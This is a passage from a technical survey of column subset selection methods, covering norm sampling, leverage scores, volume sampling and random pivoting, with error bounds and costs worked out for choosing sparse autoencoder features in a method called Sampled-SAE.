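Deshpande and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with points that all lie on one line except for a single point far from it. For example, suppose a matrix has 99 parallel columns and one column orthogonal to them, all of length 1. Two columns could represent the matrix perfectly, but 20 draws miss the orthogonal column 82% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, whose additive term for k = 2 and s = 20 is 10, ten times the energy of the missing column. They propose sampling again from what the first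 columns do not explain, an idea that leads to random pivoting.

### Directions split over many small features

Ranking by norm can also miss a strong direction because no single column in it is large. Cortinovis and Kressner construct a matrix with one column of length 1 + ε and n − 1 identical columns of length 1, all orthogonal to the long one. For k = 1, selecting by norm keeps the long column and leaves an error of n − 1. Keeping any short column instead would reproduce the other short ones and leave an error of (1 + ε)², the best rank-1 error.

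With n = 101 and ε = 0.1, the errors are 100 and 1.21. The largest column contains about 1% of the total energy, and the direction that the ranking misses contains the other 99%. The ratio between the two errors grows without bound as n increases.

The same thing could happen in a dictionary if a hundred modest features always fired together. If each feature instead covered a different context and no two fired on the same token, their columns would be orthogonal, even if their decoder vectors were nearly parallel. No single column could then approximate the others, so selecting by norm would again be optimal.

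Random norm sampling usually avoids this failure because the probability of drawing a column from a group equals the group's share of the total energy, however many columns it contains. In the example, a single draw picks one of the short columns 98.8% of the time, and the expected error is 2.39, slightly less than twice the best. With a single draw, norm sampling is the same as volume sampling, which has a relative bound with a factor of k + 1. Deshpande and colleagues' results therefore imply that, when k = 1, the expected error of a single draw is at most twice the best for every matrix.

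The chance that s draws all miss a group is (1 − q)ˢ, where q is the group's share of the energy. Sixty draws miss a group with 5% of the energy less than one time in 20. Under top-norm selection, however, a group gets into the pool only if one of its columns is large enough by itself, whatever the group's total energy.

Sampling one column from the group is enough only if the group's columns are exactly parallel. Suppose instead that half of each column's energy comes from a pattern shared by the group and half from an independent pattern of its own. One sampled column then recovers only half of the shared part of the others, because it also contains its own pattern. Nine sampled columns recover 90%, because their individual patterns partly average out. This averaging is also why the additive term in the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

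Top-norm selection has no useful additive bound either, as an example combining duplicates with a split direction shows. Suppose a pool has room for 300 features, and a matrix has 300 identical columns with an energy of 1.1 each. It also has 30,000 smaller columns with an energy of 1 each, identical to one another and orthogonal to the first group. One column from each group would reproduce the matrix perfectly. Ranking by norm fills the pool with the 300 larger columns and loses 30,000 of the total energy of 30,330, or 98.9%. With 300 random draws, the expected error is about 12, or 0.04% of the total. A larger pool doesn't solve the problem, because for any fixed pool size we can build a similar matrix with enough larger columns to fill the pool and enough smaller ones to make the loss approach 100%.

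## Leverage scores and ridge leverage scores

The norm of a column depends both on how strong the matrix's singular directions are and on how much the column contributes to each one. Leverage scores measure this contribution with some or all of the effect of strength removed. Sampling columns at random by leverage score can give relative error bounds, which norm sampling lacks. But keeping the columns with the highest leverage scores can cause a larger error than keeping those with the largest norms.

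### Three kinds of leverage score

Each right singular vector vᵢ of Z has length 1, so the square of its entry for feature j is that feature's share of direction i. A feature's squared norm and its leverage scores are all weighted sums of these shares, with different weights on the directions.

| Score of feature j | Formula | Weight on a direction with energy σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | zⱼᵀzⱼ | σ² |
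| Full leverage | zⱼᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁺zⱼ | 1, if σ² is not zero |
| Rank-k leverage | zⱼᵀ(ZₖZₖᵀ)⁺zⱼ | 1 for the k strongest directions, 0 for the rest |
| Ridge leverage | zⱼᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹zⱼ | σ²/(σ² + λ) |

Full leverage scores give every direction the same weight, whether it has half of the energy or a billionth of it. A column gets the maximum score of 1 if it is not a linear combination of the other columns. If m identical columns are orthogonal to all the others, each scores 1/m, however large they are. Murray, Demmel and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, explain that full leverage is unsuitable for low-rank approximation because every column of an invertible matrix gets the same score, even if many of the singular values are tiny. Similarly, the columns of a code matrix may all be linearly independent on a long enough text, and then every feature scores 1.

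Rank-k leverage scores weight the top k singular directions equally and exclude the rest, so they add up to k. They can change abruptly when the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values are close. For example, if two features have orthogonal columns with energies of 1.00 and 0.99, their scores for k = 1 are 1 and 0. If a slightly different text swaps the energies, the scores swap too.

Ridge leverage replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (Cohen, Musco and Musco, 2016) sets λ to the best rank-k error divided by k. A direction with energy λ then has a weight of 0.5, one with energy 10λ has 0.91, and one with energy λ/10 has 0.09. In the two-feature example, λ is 0.99 and the scores are 0.503 and 0.500, so swapping the energies hardly changes them. The ridge scores add up to at most 2k, because the k strongest directions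 contribute at most 1 each and the rest contribute at most k in total. Cohen and colleagues also prove that adding a column to the matrix never raises the ridge score of another column, which is not true of rank-k scores.

### Relative bounds for random draws

The additive term in the bound for norm sampling comes from estimating the strong directions with an error that depends on the total energy. Rank-k leverage leads to a different argument:

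1. Split every column of Z into a head, which is its part in Zₖ, and a tail, which is its part in Z − Zₖ. The tails have a total energy equal to the best rank-k error.
2. Choose some columns and write their entries in v₁ to vₖ as a table with k rows. If the table has rank k, combinations of the chosen heads reproduce Zₖ exactly.
3. Apply the same combinations to the whole columns. The heads then cause no error, and the error from the tails is at most the best rank-k error divided by s², where s is the smallest singular value of the table.

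This bound doesn't include the total energy and requires only that s is not too small. Drawing columns by rank-k leverage favors those with large entries in the table.

Drineas and colleagues draw each column with probability proportional to its rank-k score. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the norm of the remainder is at most 1 + ε times the best possible for rank k. The expected number of columns is k log k · log(1/δ)/ε², up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. A version that fixes the number of columns in advance has k² in place of k log k.

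Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge scores. For a fixed failure probability, about k log k + k/ε draws, again up to a constant, give a projection error of at most 1 + ε times the best rank-k error. Their proof splits the draws into two groups. The first, of roughly k log k draws, approximates the matrix to within a constant factor. The second captures what the first misses. It needs no new scores because a column's ridge score, multiplied by λ and a constant, is at least as large as the column's energy that the first group leaves unexplained.

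### Protection for individual directions

A bound on the total error can still allow a method to lose one direction completely. Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove a spectral guarantee, which needs about k log(k/δ)/ε² draws. Let C contain the sampled columns, each rescaled to compensate for its probability of selection. For every pattern u of length 1 over the tokens,

(1 − ε)‖uᵀC‖² − ελ ≤ ‖uᵀZ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖uᵀC‖² + ελ.

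The sample's energy along every direction is therefore correct up to a multiplicative error of ε and an additive error of ελ. For directions with energy above λ, the additive error can be included in the multiplicative one, so the sampled and correct energies differ by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

If u is orthogonal to all the sampled columns, ‖uᵀC‖² is zero, so the inequality gives ‖uᵀZ‖² ≤ ελ. Projecting Z onto the sampled columns therefore removes at most ελ of energy from any single feature. A feature that never fires on the same token as any other has a column orthogonal to all the rest, so the sample must include it if its energy exceeds ελ. How often the feature fires matters only through its energy.

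A relative bound on the total error is much weaker for a single feature than the spectral guarantee. With k = 60 and ε = 0.1, the relative bound allows one feature to lose up to 66λ, while the spectral guarantee allows at most 0.1λ.

### Keeping the highest scores

Sampled-SAE ranks features instead of drawing them at random, so guarantees for rankings would be more relevant to it. In 1972 Jolliffe proposed keeping the columns with the highest rank-k leverage scores. The rule worked well in practice, but it had no error bound until Papailiopoulos, Kyrillidis and Boutsidis proved one in *Provable Deterministic Leverage Score Sampling* (2014). Their algorithm adds columns from the highest score down until the remaining scores sum to less than ε, and always keeps at least k columns. The projection error is then less than the best rank-k error divided by 1 − ε. This agrees with the argument above,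 because omitting columns lowers s² from 1 by at most the sum of their scores.

However, the algorithm may have to keep nearly all the features. If all the scores are equal, it must keep more than a fraction 1 − ε/k of them. For a dictionary of 65,536 features with k = 60 and ε = 0.5, that is about 65,000.

Papailiopoulos and colleagues show that fewer columns are enough if the scores follow a steep power law, in which the i-th highest score is proportional to 1/i^α with α greater than 1. They fitted power laws to the top 1,000 scores of 16 datasets, including social networks, citation networks and medical images, with k = 10. Many of the exponents were above 1, and only a few were below it.

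But their formula for the number of columns is of little use at k = 10. No score can exceed 1 and the scores must add up to 10, so they can follow an exact power law only if α is at most about 1.11. With that exponent and ε = 0.5, the formula allows about 10²⁴ columns. Real scores might instead be concentrated in a few dozen columns, and the algorithm would then keep few. It is safer to sort the actual scores and count how many columns the rule would keep than to rely on a fitted exponent.

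*Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (McCurdy, 2018) applies the same idea to ridge scores. If the omitted scores add up to less than ε, where ε < ¼, the projection error is at most 1 + 4ε times the best rank-k error. A spectral guarantee also holds without rescaling the columns. The number of columns needed again depends on how fast the scores fall, and McCurdy found that they fall steeply in genetic data from brain tumours.

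| Rule | Number of columns | Limit on error, relative to the best for rank k |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws by rank-k score (Drineas and colleagues) | Order of k log k/ε² | (1 + ε)² |
| Random draws by ridge score (Cohen and colleagues) | Order of k log k + k/ε | 1 + ε |
| Highest rank-k scores (Papailiopoulos and colleagues) | Until omitted scores total less than ε | 1/(1 − ε) |
| Highest ridge scores (McCurdy) | Until omitted scores total less than ε | 1 + 4ε |

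All the limits in the table are for the squared error, and the random rules have a small chance of failure.

### Why k columns are not enough

None of these theorems covers a method that keeps the k columns with the highest scores. The earlier four-column matrix, whose two largest columns are parallel, shows how such a method can fail. Its three directions have energies of 200, 50 and 1, so for k = 2 the best error is 1 and λ is 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the expected error when matrix columns are drawn at random in proportion to their scores.

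| Score | Values for columns 1 to 4 | Two highest | Error | Two draws | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 100, 100, 50, 1 | 1 and 2 | 51 | 41.3 | 6.4 |
| Full leverage | 0.50, 0.50, 1, 1 | 3 and 4 | 200 | 111.6 | 4.4 |
| Rank-2 leverage | 0.50, 0.50, 1, 0 | 3 and either 1 or 2 | 1 | 63.5 | 1.2 |
| Ridge leverage | 0.50, 0.50, 0.99, 0.67 | 3 and 4 | 200 | 98.1 | 2.3 |

Ranking by full leverage misses the strongest direction because columns 1 and 2 are copies that split its leverage, so each scores only 0.5. With a hundred copies, each would score 0.01. Ranking by norm selects redundant copies, whereas ranking by full leverage can omit all of them. In a dictionary, full-leverage ranking can therefore miss a common pattern because many features represent it.

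Ranking columns by ridge leverage score fails in the same way here. Column 4 has an energy of 1, twice λ, so its score is fairly high. Up to 2k directions can have energy of at least λ, and a method that keeps only k columns may keep columns that cover the weaker ones. Keeping the three columns with the highest ridge scores would add column 1 or 2 and reproduce the matrix exactly.

Ranking columns by rank-2 leverage can find a best pair, but it can also fail. Suppose a matrix has 100 identical columns of energy 1 each, and two identical columns of energy 10 each, orthogonal to the first group. For k = 2, the rank-2 scores are 0.01 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one. Selecting the two highest-scoring columns therefore takes both from the small group and loses the large group's total energy of 100, although one column from each group would leave no error.

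*Generalized Leverage Scores* (Ordozgoiti, Matakos and Gionis, 2022) proves that the rank-k scores of the chosen columns add up to at most the overlap between their span and the k strongest directions. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, and its maximum is k. A high total therefore guarantees a good choice, but some good choices have lower totals. For example, columns 1 and 3 capture both of the strongest directions completely, but their scores total only 1.5.

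Random draws need extra columns because they can repeat themselves. Every leverage rule in the table has a larger expected error than norm sampling with two draws, since leverage gives less priority to the strongest direction, but a smaller one with ten draws. *Make the Most of What You Have* (Epperly, 2025) describes a matrix whose columns form r equal groups. Suppose a dictionary has 60 such groups of features, each group always fires together, and no two groups share a token. One feature from each group is enough, but 60 independent draws would almost never find all the groups, and finding them takes 281 draws on average. Independent sampling therefore does need the extra draws that the factor log k in the theorems accounts for.

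Even an ideal choice of columns may need more than k of them to reach a relative error of 1 + ε. Papailiopoulos and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of k/ε columns, which is 600 features when k = 60 and ε = 0.1.

### Do column norms approximate leverage scores?

Squared column norms are quick to compute, and they can stand in for full leverage scores when all the nonzero singular values are equal, because the two scores then weight the directions in the same way. Otherwise, the ratio of full leverage to squared norm can vary between columns by as much as the strongest direction's energy divided by the weakest's. In the four-column matrix, the ratio varies by this maximum factor of 200, from 0.005 for column 1 to 1 for column 4.

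If all the columns are orthogonal, every column has a full leverage of 1, however much their norms differ. Norms are then useless as estimates of full leverage, even though top-norm selection is optimal. But a column with energy e has a ridge score of e/(e + λ), which rises with e, so ridge scores and norms rank the columns identically. Switching from norms to ridge scores should therefore change little for features that rarely fire with others. Ridge scores are also nearly proportional to squared norms if λ is much larger than the energy of every direction, which can happen when the energy is spread thinly over far more than k directions.

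For random draws, norms don't have to match leverage closely. Drineas and colleagues allow approximate probabilities, as long as each is at least some fraction β of the exact one. Murray and colleagues show that, for full leverage, drawing 1/β times as many columns compensates for the approximation. The table of weights gives a value of β for norm sampling. A column's squared norm is at least σₖ² times its rank-k score, so

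β ≥ kσₖ²/‖Z‖².

In the four-column matrix with k = 2, this bound is 100/251, or about 0.4, so norm sampling needs at most 2.5 times as many draws. But if k = 60 and the 60th direction has 0.01% of the total energy, the bound on β is only 0.006, and norm sampling could need 167 times as many draws. Norms are a reasonable substitute for leverage when each of the k directions has a fair share of the energy, but they protect weak directions poorly, and protecting those directions is the main reason to use leverage.

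### Which rescalings matter

Leverage scores have a reputation for not depending on scale, but this is only partly true. In the least-squares problems that Epperly and colleagues discuss, the task is to select rows, and changing the coordinates of the columns leaves the rows' leverage unchanged. Selecting features means selecting columns, so the roles are reversed:

- Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant changes none of the leverage scores, provided λ is recomputed.
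- Multiplying each token's row by its own nonzero weight leaves full leverage unchanged, but can change rank-k and ridge leverage because it alters the singular values.
- Multiplying one feature's column by a constant can change all three.

Ordozgoiti and colleagues give an exact formula for the last case. If a column has full leverage ℓ and we multiply it by α, its new score is α²ℓ/(1 + (α² − 1)ℓ). Doubling column 1 of the four-column matrix raises its score from 0.5 to 0.8, and column 2 falls to 0.2. Rescaling a column doesn't change a score of 1. The convention that decoder vectors have length 1 therefore affects energy, and it also affects leverage unless every feature is linearly independent of the others.

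### Leverage scores of pre-activations

Sampled-SAE, in its equations, scores features by their pre-activations, which are a linear function of the inputs, so leverage scores take a simple form. The formulas below are derived from the encoder equation and are not published results.

Let wⱼ be the encoder vector of feature j, with its bias appended if the encoder has one. Let W be the matrix with columns wⱼ, and let X̃ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs with the offset b subtracted and a 1 appended to match any bias. The matrix of pre-activations is then A = X̃W.

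1. Every row of A is a combination of the rows of W.
2. If the inputs span all their dimensions, the reverse is also true, so A and W have the same row space. This needs at least as many tokens as dimensions.
3. Full leverage depends only on the row space, so A and W have the same scores. If the encoder vectors also span all the dimensions, the scores are

ℓⱼ = wⱼᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wⱼ.

Murray and colleagues state the general rule behind step 3 for the rows of a product of two matrices.

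Full leverage doesn't depend on the inputs, so a feature has the same score whether it fires on 20% of a text or never fires at all. The scores might still correlate with firing frequency in a particular encoder, because a strongly negative bias tends to make a feature rare. If Sampled-SAE ranked features by this score, it would choose the same candidate pool for every batch until training changed the encoder.

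Ridge leverage does depend on the text. Let G = X̃ᵀX̃ be the Gram matrix of the inputs, which records how much energy they have in each direction and how their entries vary together. Then

τⱼ = wⱼᵀ(WWᵀ + λG⁻¹)⁻¹wⱼ.

G⁻¹ is large in directions where the inputs have little energy, so the formula gives lower scores to encoder vectors that rely on those directions. But the text affects the score only through G and λ, and G determines λ once k and the encoder are fixed. Two texts with the same G therefore give identical ridge scores, even if a feature fires on many tokens in one and few in the other.

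These formulas stop applying once ReLU or BatchTopK has set some values to zero, because the table is then no longer a linear function of the inputs.

### The cost of leverage scores

Leverage scores take more computation than norms. For pre-activations, the extra computation is easy to estimate from the formulas. With B tokens, d input dimensions and n features, one pass through the encoder takes about Bdn multiplications. Computing WWᵀ takes d²n, and scoring every feature takes about d²n more. The total is about 2d²n, or 2d/B encoder passes.

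At the size of Sampled-SAE's experiments (d = 768 and B = 4,096), computing the scores would take 0.375 of an encoder pass per batch, and computing G and λ would add a few percent of a pass. A training step also computes gradients, so the whole step would slow down by less than 37.5%. The extra compute is therefore a weak objection at this size, but a stronger one for wider models with the same batch size. At 4,096 dimensions, the scores would take two extra passes. A better reason to avoid leverage scores of pre-activations is that they depend so little on what the features do on the text.

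Scoring the values after ReLU would solve that problem but lose the shortcut. A direct calculation on a dense table takes about 2B²n multiplications, equivalent to nearly 11 encoder passes in the same experiments. Murray and colleagues describe a faster approximation that compresses the matrix with random projections before estimating the scores, and Epperly and colleagues say that crude estimates are good enough in practice. Cohen and colleagues approximate ridge scores by repeatedly sampling columns. The running time of their method depends mainly on the number of nonzero entries, so it could suit a finished code matrix, which is mostly zeros.

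Scores that are quick to compute still don't guarantee an efficient selection. Epperly reports that available programs for ridge sampling of symmetric matrices read two to three times as many entries as methods that choose columns one at a time, and can be many orders of magnitude less accurate for the same number of columns. When the leverage scores for a least-squares problem are not already available, Epperly and colleagues recommend testing alternatives such as volume sampling, which can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

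## Volume sampling and random pivoting

Norms and leverage scores are assigned to each column separately, so a method that relies on them can keep several copies of one column or miss all of them. Volume sampling assigns probabilities to whole sets of columns, and a set that contains an exact duplicate has probability zero. Among methods that keep exactly k columns, volume sampling has the best possible worst-case error factor. Exact volume sampling is slow on a large matrix, but some related methods are faster. One of them, random pivoting, adds a single step to norm sampling.

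### How volume sampling avoids duplicates

Two columns span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and k columns span the k-dimensional equivalent. Volume sampling draws a set S of k columns with probability proportional to the squared volume of that shape:

P(S) = Vol(S)² / (the sum of Vol(T)² over all sets T of k columns).

The squared volume of a set of columns is a product with one factor per column. The first factor is the energy of the first column, the second is the energy left in the second column after projecting out the first, the third is the energy left in the third column after projecting out the first two, and so on. Each column therefore counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones, so an exact copy of an earlier column contributes a factor of zero.

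A near copy of a selected feature adds little volume. Features a and b from the first example share 98% of their tokens and have an energy of 0.2 each, but projecting out a leaves b with only 0.0079. Their squared area is therefore 0.2 × 0.0079 = 0.0016. Feature c has an energy of only 0.02 but overlaps with neither, so the squared area of a and c is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Volume sampling therefore draws a and c together about 2.5 times as often as a and b.

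In the four-column matrix with two parallel columns, the possible pairs for k = 2 are:

| Pair | Squared volume | Probability | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| 3 with 1 or 2 | 5,000 each | 0.976 in total | 1 |
| 4 with 1 or 2 | 100 each | 0.020 in total | 50 |
| 3 and 4 | 50 | 0.005 | 200 |

The expected error is 2.93, compared with 41.3 for two draws by norm sampling. Column 4, the weakest, enters the set only 2.4% of the time, although no other column can reproduce any of it.

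### The k + 1 bound

Deshpande and colleagues proved in 2006 that the expected projection error of volume sampling is at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error. For the four-column matrix, this gives a limit of 3.

The proof uses the elementary symmetric polynomials of the squared singular values. The k-th one, eₖ, is the sum of all products of k different squared singular values. For energies of 200, 50 and 1, e₂ is 200·50 + 200·1 + 50·1 = 10,250, and e₃ is 200·50·1 = 10,000. The argument has four steps:

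1. The squared volumes of all sets of k columns add up to eₖ. Deshpande and Rademacher (2010), in *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection*, present this as a generalisation of a familiar fact, the case k = 1, in which the column energies add up to the squared singular values.
2. Adding column j to a set S multiplies the squared volume by the energy of j that S leaves unexplained. The projection error of S is therefore the sum of Vol(S ∪ j)²/Vol(S)² over all columns j.
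3. Averaging over the random draw multiplies each of these terms by Vol(S)²/eₖ, so Vol(S)² cancels. Every set of k + 1 columns then appears k + 1 times, once for each column that could have come last. The expected error is exactly (k + 1)eₖ₊₁/eₖ.
4. Every product in eₖ₊₁ contains at least one squared singular value after the k-th. Taking out that factor leaves a product that belongs to eₖ, so eₖ₊₁ is at most eₖ times the best rank-k error.

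Kozyrev and Osinsky (2026), in *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling*, use the exact formula from step 3. It depends only on the singular values, so a researcher who knows them can compute the expected error without drawing any columns. If n orthogonal columns each have energy 1, the formula gives n − k, which is the best rank-k error. The expected error gets close to k + 1 times the best rank-k error only when the energies drop steeply after the k-th direction.

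Keeping more columns than the target rank improves the factor considerably. Suppose the method draws s columns and compares its error with the best rank-r error, where r is at most s. Every product of s + 1 energies contains at least s + 1 − r factors from beyond the r-th direction, so step 4 gains a factor of s + 1 − r. The expected error is then at most

(s + 1)/(s − r + 1) = 1 + r/(s − r + 1)

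times the best rank-r error, the form that Epperly and colleagues give. For Sampled-SAE's K = 60, a pool of 300 features would have an expected error of at most 1.25 times the best rank-60 error. The bound for 300 draws by norm is the best rank-60 error plus 20% of the total energy. A relative error of 1 + ε takes r/ε + r − 1 columns, or 659 for r = 60 and ε = 0.1, close to the worst-case minimum of 600.

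With exactly k columns, no method can improve on the factor k + 1 for every matrix. Deshpande and colleagues gave an example with k + 1 columns, and the same problem can arise in a small dictionary. Suppose two specific features never fire together and each has an energy of 1. A broad feature fires at the same strength whenever either of them does, and also on a few tokens of its own, which add an energy of 0.01. Any two of these columns nearly determine the third. The best rank-2 approximation spreads the small mismatch over all three columns and has an error of 0.0033. Keeping any two columns exactly puts the whole mismatch on the third, which gives an error of about 0.01, three times the best. With k specific features and one broad one, the ratio approaches k + 1 as the mismatch shrinks.

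### Determinantal point processes and ridge leverage scores

Volume sampling belongs to a family of random subsets called determinantal point processes (DPPs), in which similar items rarely appear together. *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (Tran, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) traces DPPs to quantum mechanics, where they describe particles that cannot share a state.

A DPP on the columns of Z uses a matrix L with one row and one column per feature. It selects each set S with probability proportional to the determinant of the block of L formed by the rows and columns for the features in S. If L is ZᵀZ, that determinant is the squared volume, and restricting the DPP to sets of size k gives volume sampling. Without the restriction, the number of columns is random, and dividing L by a constant λ controls how many the DPP tends to keep.

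The probability that a DPP includes a particular column has a simple form. Grigori and Xue (2026), in *Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes*, give the relevant matrix as K = L(L + I)⁻¹. Column j appears with probability Kⱼⱼ, and columns i and j appear together with probability KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ². Substituting L = ZᵀZ/λ gives

Kⱼⱼ = zⱼᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹zⱼ,

which is exactly the ridge leverage score of feature j. The subtracted term Kᵢⱼ² is the repulsion between similar columns. Sampling columns independently by ridge leverage keeps the first part of the rule and drops the second.

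In the four-column matrix, with λ = 0.5 as before, the parallel columns 1 and 2 each have a ridge score of about 0.5. Sampling each column independently with these probabilities keeps both copies 25% of the time and neither copy another 25%. The DPP selects each column with the same probability as independent sampling, but because of repulsion it never keeps both copies, and it misses both only 0.25% of the time.

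Rank-k leverage has a similar interpretation. Let Vₖ hold the top k right singular vectors as its columns. A DPP with K = VₖVₖᵀ always selects exactly k columns, and the probability that it includes a given column equals that column's rank-k leverage score. Grigori and Xue therefore describe leverage sampling as an approximation to this DPP that matches only the single-column probabilities.

### Random pivoting

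Random pivoting approaches the same goal from norm sampling. It works as follows:

1. Draw one column with probability proportional to its squared norm.
2. Subtract from every column its projection onto the chosen one.
3. Measure the norms of what remains, and draw the next column from these.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough.

After step 2, the chosen column and all its exact copies have norm zero, so the method cannot draw them again. For the four-column matrix, two picks give a best pair 97.9% of the time, and the expected error is 2.28, slightly lower than volume sampling's.

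Like volume sampling, random pivoting favours sets with large volume, but it also favours sequences of picks that reduce the total remaining energy early. The probability of a sequence is a product of fractions, one for each pick. Each numerator is the chosen column's remaining energy, and the numerators multiply to the squared volume of the set. Each denominator is the total energy remaining before that pick, so it is smaller when earlier picks have removed more energy. Grigori and Xue call the resulting distribution a "trace-penalized" DPP, since the remaining energy is the trace of a matrix.

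Column-pivoted QR is the deterministic version of random pivoting. At each step it takes the column with the largest remaining norm, which greedily maximizes the volume. Finding the k columns with the largest volume is NP-hard, and Deshpande and Rademacher cite a proof that even approximating that volume to within certain exponential factors is NP-hard.

Column-pivoted QR usually works well, but Epperly and colleagues describe two weaknesses. First, Kahan found matrices in 1966 on which its error exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of columns kept. Second, even on less unusual matrices, it can pick too many isolated columns with large norms and too few that represent the bulk of the matrix. For k = 1, it is identical to top-norm selection and fails on the same matrices.

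### How many picks random pivoting needs

Most of the theory covers random pivoting on the symmetric matrix ZᵀZ, where it is called randomly pivoted Cholesky. Pivoting on Z and on ZᵀZ selects columns with the same probabilities, and the error for ZᵀZ equals the projection error of Z, so the results also apply to pivoting on Z.

Epperly (2026), in *A new analysis of the randomly pivoted Cholesky algorithm*, proves that for every matrix the expected error is at most 1 + ε times the best rank-r error after

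r/ε + 2r√(log r) + r log(1/ε) + 2.3r

picks, where ε is below 1. GPT 5.6-Sol (Pro) supplied most of the argument, and produced the main theorem in just over two hours after Epperly had looked for such a result for years. Epperly and colleagues report that newer techniques reduce the number of picks to the order of r/ε + r log log r.

The proof combines the sequence probabilities above with the symmetric polynomials. Suppose the final error after k picks is still more than 1 + ε times the best rank-r error. The error never rises from one pick to the next, so it was at least that large before every pick. All the denominators are then large, which makes such sequences improbable. Adding up the squared volumes of all the possible sequences gives k! times eₖ, and a bound on eₖ cancels most of the remaining terms. The probability of ending with such a large error is at most

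k!/(k − r)! · (1 + ε)^−(k − r).

The first factor grows roughly as kʳ, and the second shrinks exponentially. For r = 60, 620 picks have less than a 0.5% chance of leaving more than twice the best error.

For r = 60 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the expected error requires 1,119 picks, compared with 659 columns for volume sampling. An older bound in Epperly's thesis replaces everything after r/ε with r log(1/(εη)), where η is the best rank-r error as a share of the total energy. The older bound is better when η is large. If the best rank-60 approximation misses half of the energy, it requires 780 picks.

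The share η also determines how much the bound for random pivoting improves on the bound for norm sampling. With η = 50% and 300 picks, the expected error is at most 66% of the total energy for random pivoting and 70% for norm sampling. With η = 1% and 340 picks, the bounds are 2% and 18.6%, respectively. A relative bound is therefore most useful for matrices that a low-rank approximation can fit closely. The activations in a large dictionary may spread over too many directions for a close fit.

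These guarantees require extra picks. Colbrook and Stepaniants (2026) prove in *Numerical Linear Algebra, Explained* that with exactly r picks, the error can approach 2ʳ times the best rank-r error. This refutes a conjecture in Epperly's thesis that a much smaller factor would suffice. The matrices in their proof have r + 1 columns, and each direction is vastly weaker than the one before. Such matrices can arise from non-negative columns, so code matrices could in principle have this form, but their energies would have to span an enormous range.

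The exponential factor plausibly comes from committing to columns one at a time. Grigori and Xue study a related method that selects columns in stages and never discards earlier choices. Each stage contributes a factor of 1 plus the number of columns chosen in it, and their bound multiplies these factors together. Choosing 60 columns at once gives 61, choosing them in two stages of 30 gives 31 × 31 = 961, and choosing them one at a time gives 2⁶⁰. A researcher who extends an existing selection instead of starting again therefore gets a weaker guarantee.

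Epperly also proves a bound on the loss in any single direction, as Cohen and colleagues did for ridge sampling. Let d be the sum of the ridge leverage scores at a threshold μ. After 30d·log(16d/δ) picks, no direction has more than μ of energy left, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constants make the bound impractical at the size of a Sampled-SAE batch. With d = 120 and δ = 0.1, it requires about 35,500 picks, but a batch of 4,096 tokens has at most 4,096 independent columns, so random pivoting reproduces the matrix exactly after at most 4,096 picks.

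The logarithm in this bound is unavoidable because, as in leverage sampling, the last few features take many draws to find. Following Epperly's example, suppose 60 orthogonal features have equal energy and together hold half of the total, while a huge number of tiny orthogonal features hold the other half. Collecting all 60 takes about 341 draws on average, whereas top-norm selection would pick these 60 features first.

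### Pivoting on the singular vectors

Cortinovis and Kressner's adaptive randomized pivoting recovers the factor k + 1 with exactly k columns. It runs random pivoting on the singular vectors instead of on Z:

1. Compute the top k right singular vectors of Z and arrange them so that every feature has a row of k numbers. The squared length of this row is the feature's rank-k leverage score.
2. Draw a feature with probability proportional to the squared length of its row.
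3. Remove from every row its component along the chosen row, and draw again from the new lengths until there are k features.

The squared lengths add up to k at the start, and each pick lowers the sum by exactly 1. The denominators of the selection probabilities are therefore k, k − 1 and so on down to 1 for every sequence of picks, so the probability of a sequence is proportional to its squared volume, as in volume sampling. Epperly (2025), in *Adaptive Randomized Pivoting and Volume Sampling*, uses this equivalence to give a short proof that the expected error is at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error.

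In the four-column matrix with k = 2, adaptive randomized pivoting always selects a best pair, while two independent draws from the same leverage scores have an expected error of 63.5. The pivoting method succeeds here because it ignores everything outside the top two directions. For the same reason, it never selects column 4, which volume sampling occasionally selects.

Epperly also gives a faster way to make the draws. The algorithm proposes a feature according to its original leverage score, then accepts it with probability equal to the fraction of its squared length that lies outside the span of the features already picked, so it always rejects an exact copy of a chosen feature. On average it needs k log k proposals, up to a constant factor, and it avoids updating every row after every pick.

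Exact volume sampling on Z adds one random choice to this procedure. It first picks a set of k singular directions with probability proportional to the product of their energies, then pivots on those. In the four-column matrix, it picks the two strongest directions 97.6% of the time.

Osinsky's method makes the selection deterministic. Let E be the part of Z outside the top k directions. At each step, the method chooses the feature whose column in E has the least energy relative to the squared length of its row of singular vectors, then updates E and the singular vectors. Epperly and colleagues derive the guarantee by comparing this choice with a random one. The first random pick raises the expected error of the approximation by a factor of at most (k + 1)/k, and the best pick is no worse than the average. The factors for the later steps are k/(k − 1), then (k − 1)/(k − 2), and so on down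 to 2. The product of all the factors, including the first, is k + 1.

Unlike rankings by norm or leverage, Osinsky's method achieves the best possible worst-case factor while keeping exactly k columns and making no random draws. It does this by recalculating its scores after choosing each column, so no fixed ranking of the features could replace it.

### Costs

The table gives the leading terms, without constant factors, for a dense matrix with N tokens and n features. The last column compares them with one pass through Sampled-SAE's encoder, for k = 60, N = 4,096, n = 65,536 and 768 input dimensions.

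| Method | Leading cost | Share of an encoder pass |
|---|---|---|
| Column norms | Nn | 0.1% |
| Adaptive randomized pivoting with a fast sketch | Nn + nk² | 0.2% |
| Random pivoting or column-pivoted QR | Nnk | 8% |
| Osinsky's method, once the singular vectors are available | Nnk | 8% |
| Exact volume sampling | N²n | 530% |

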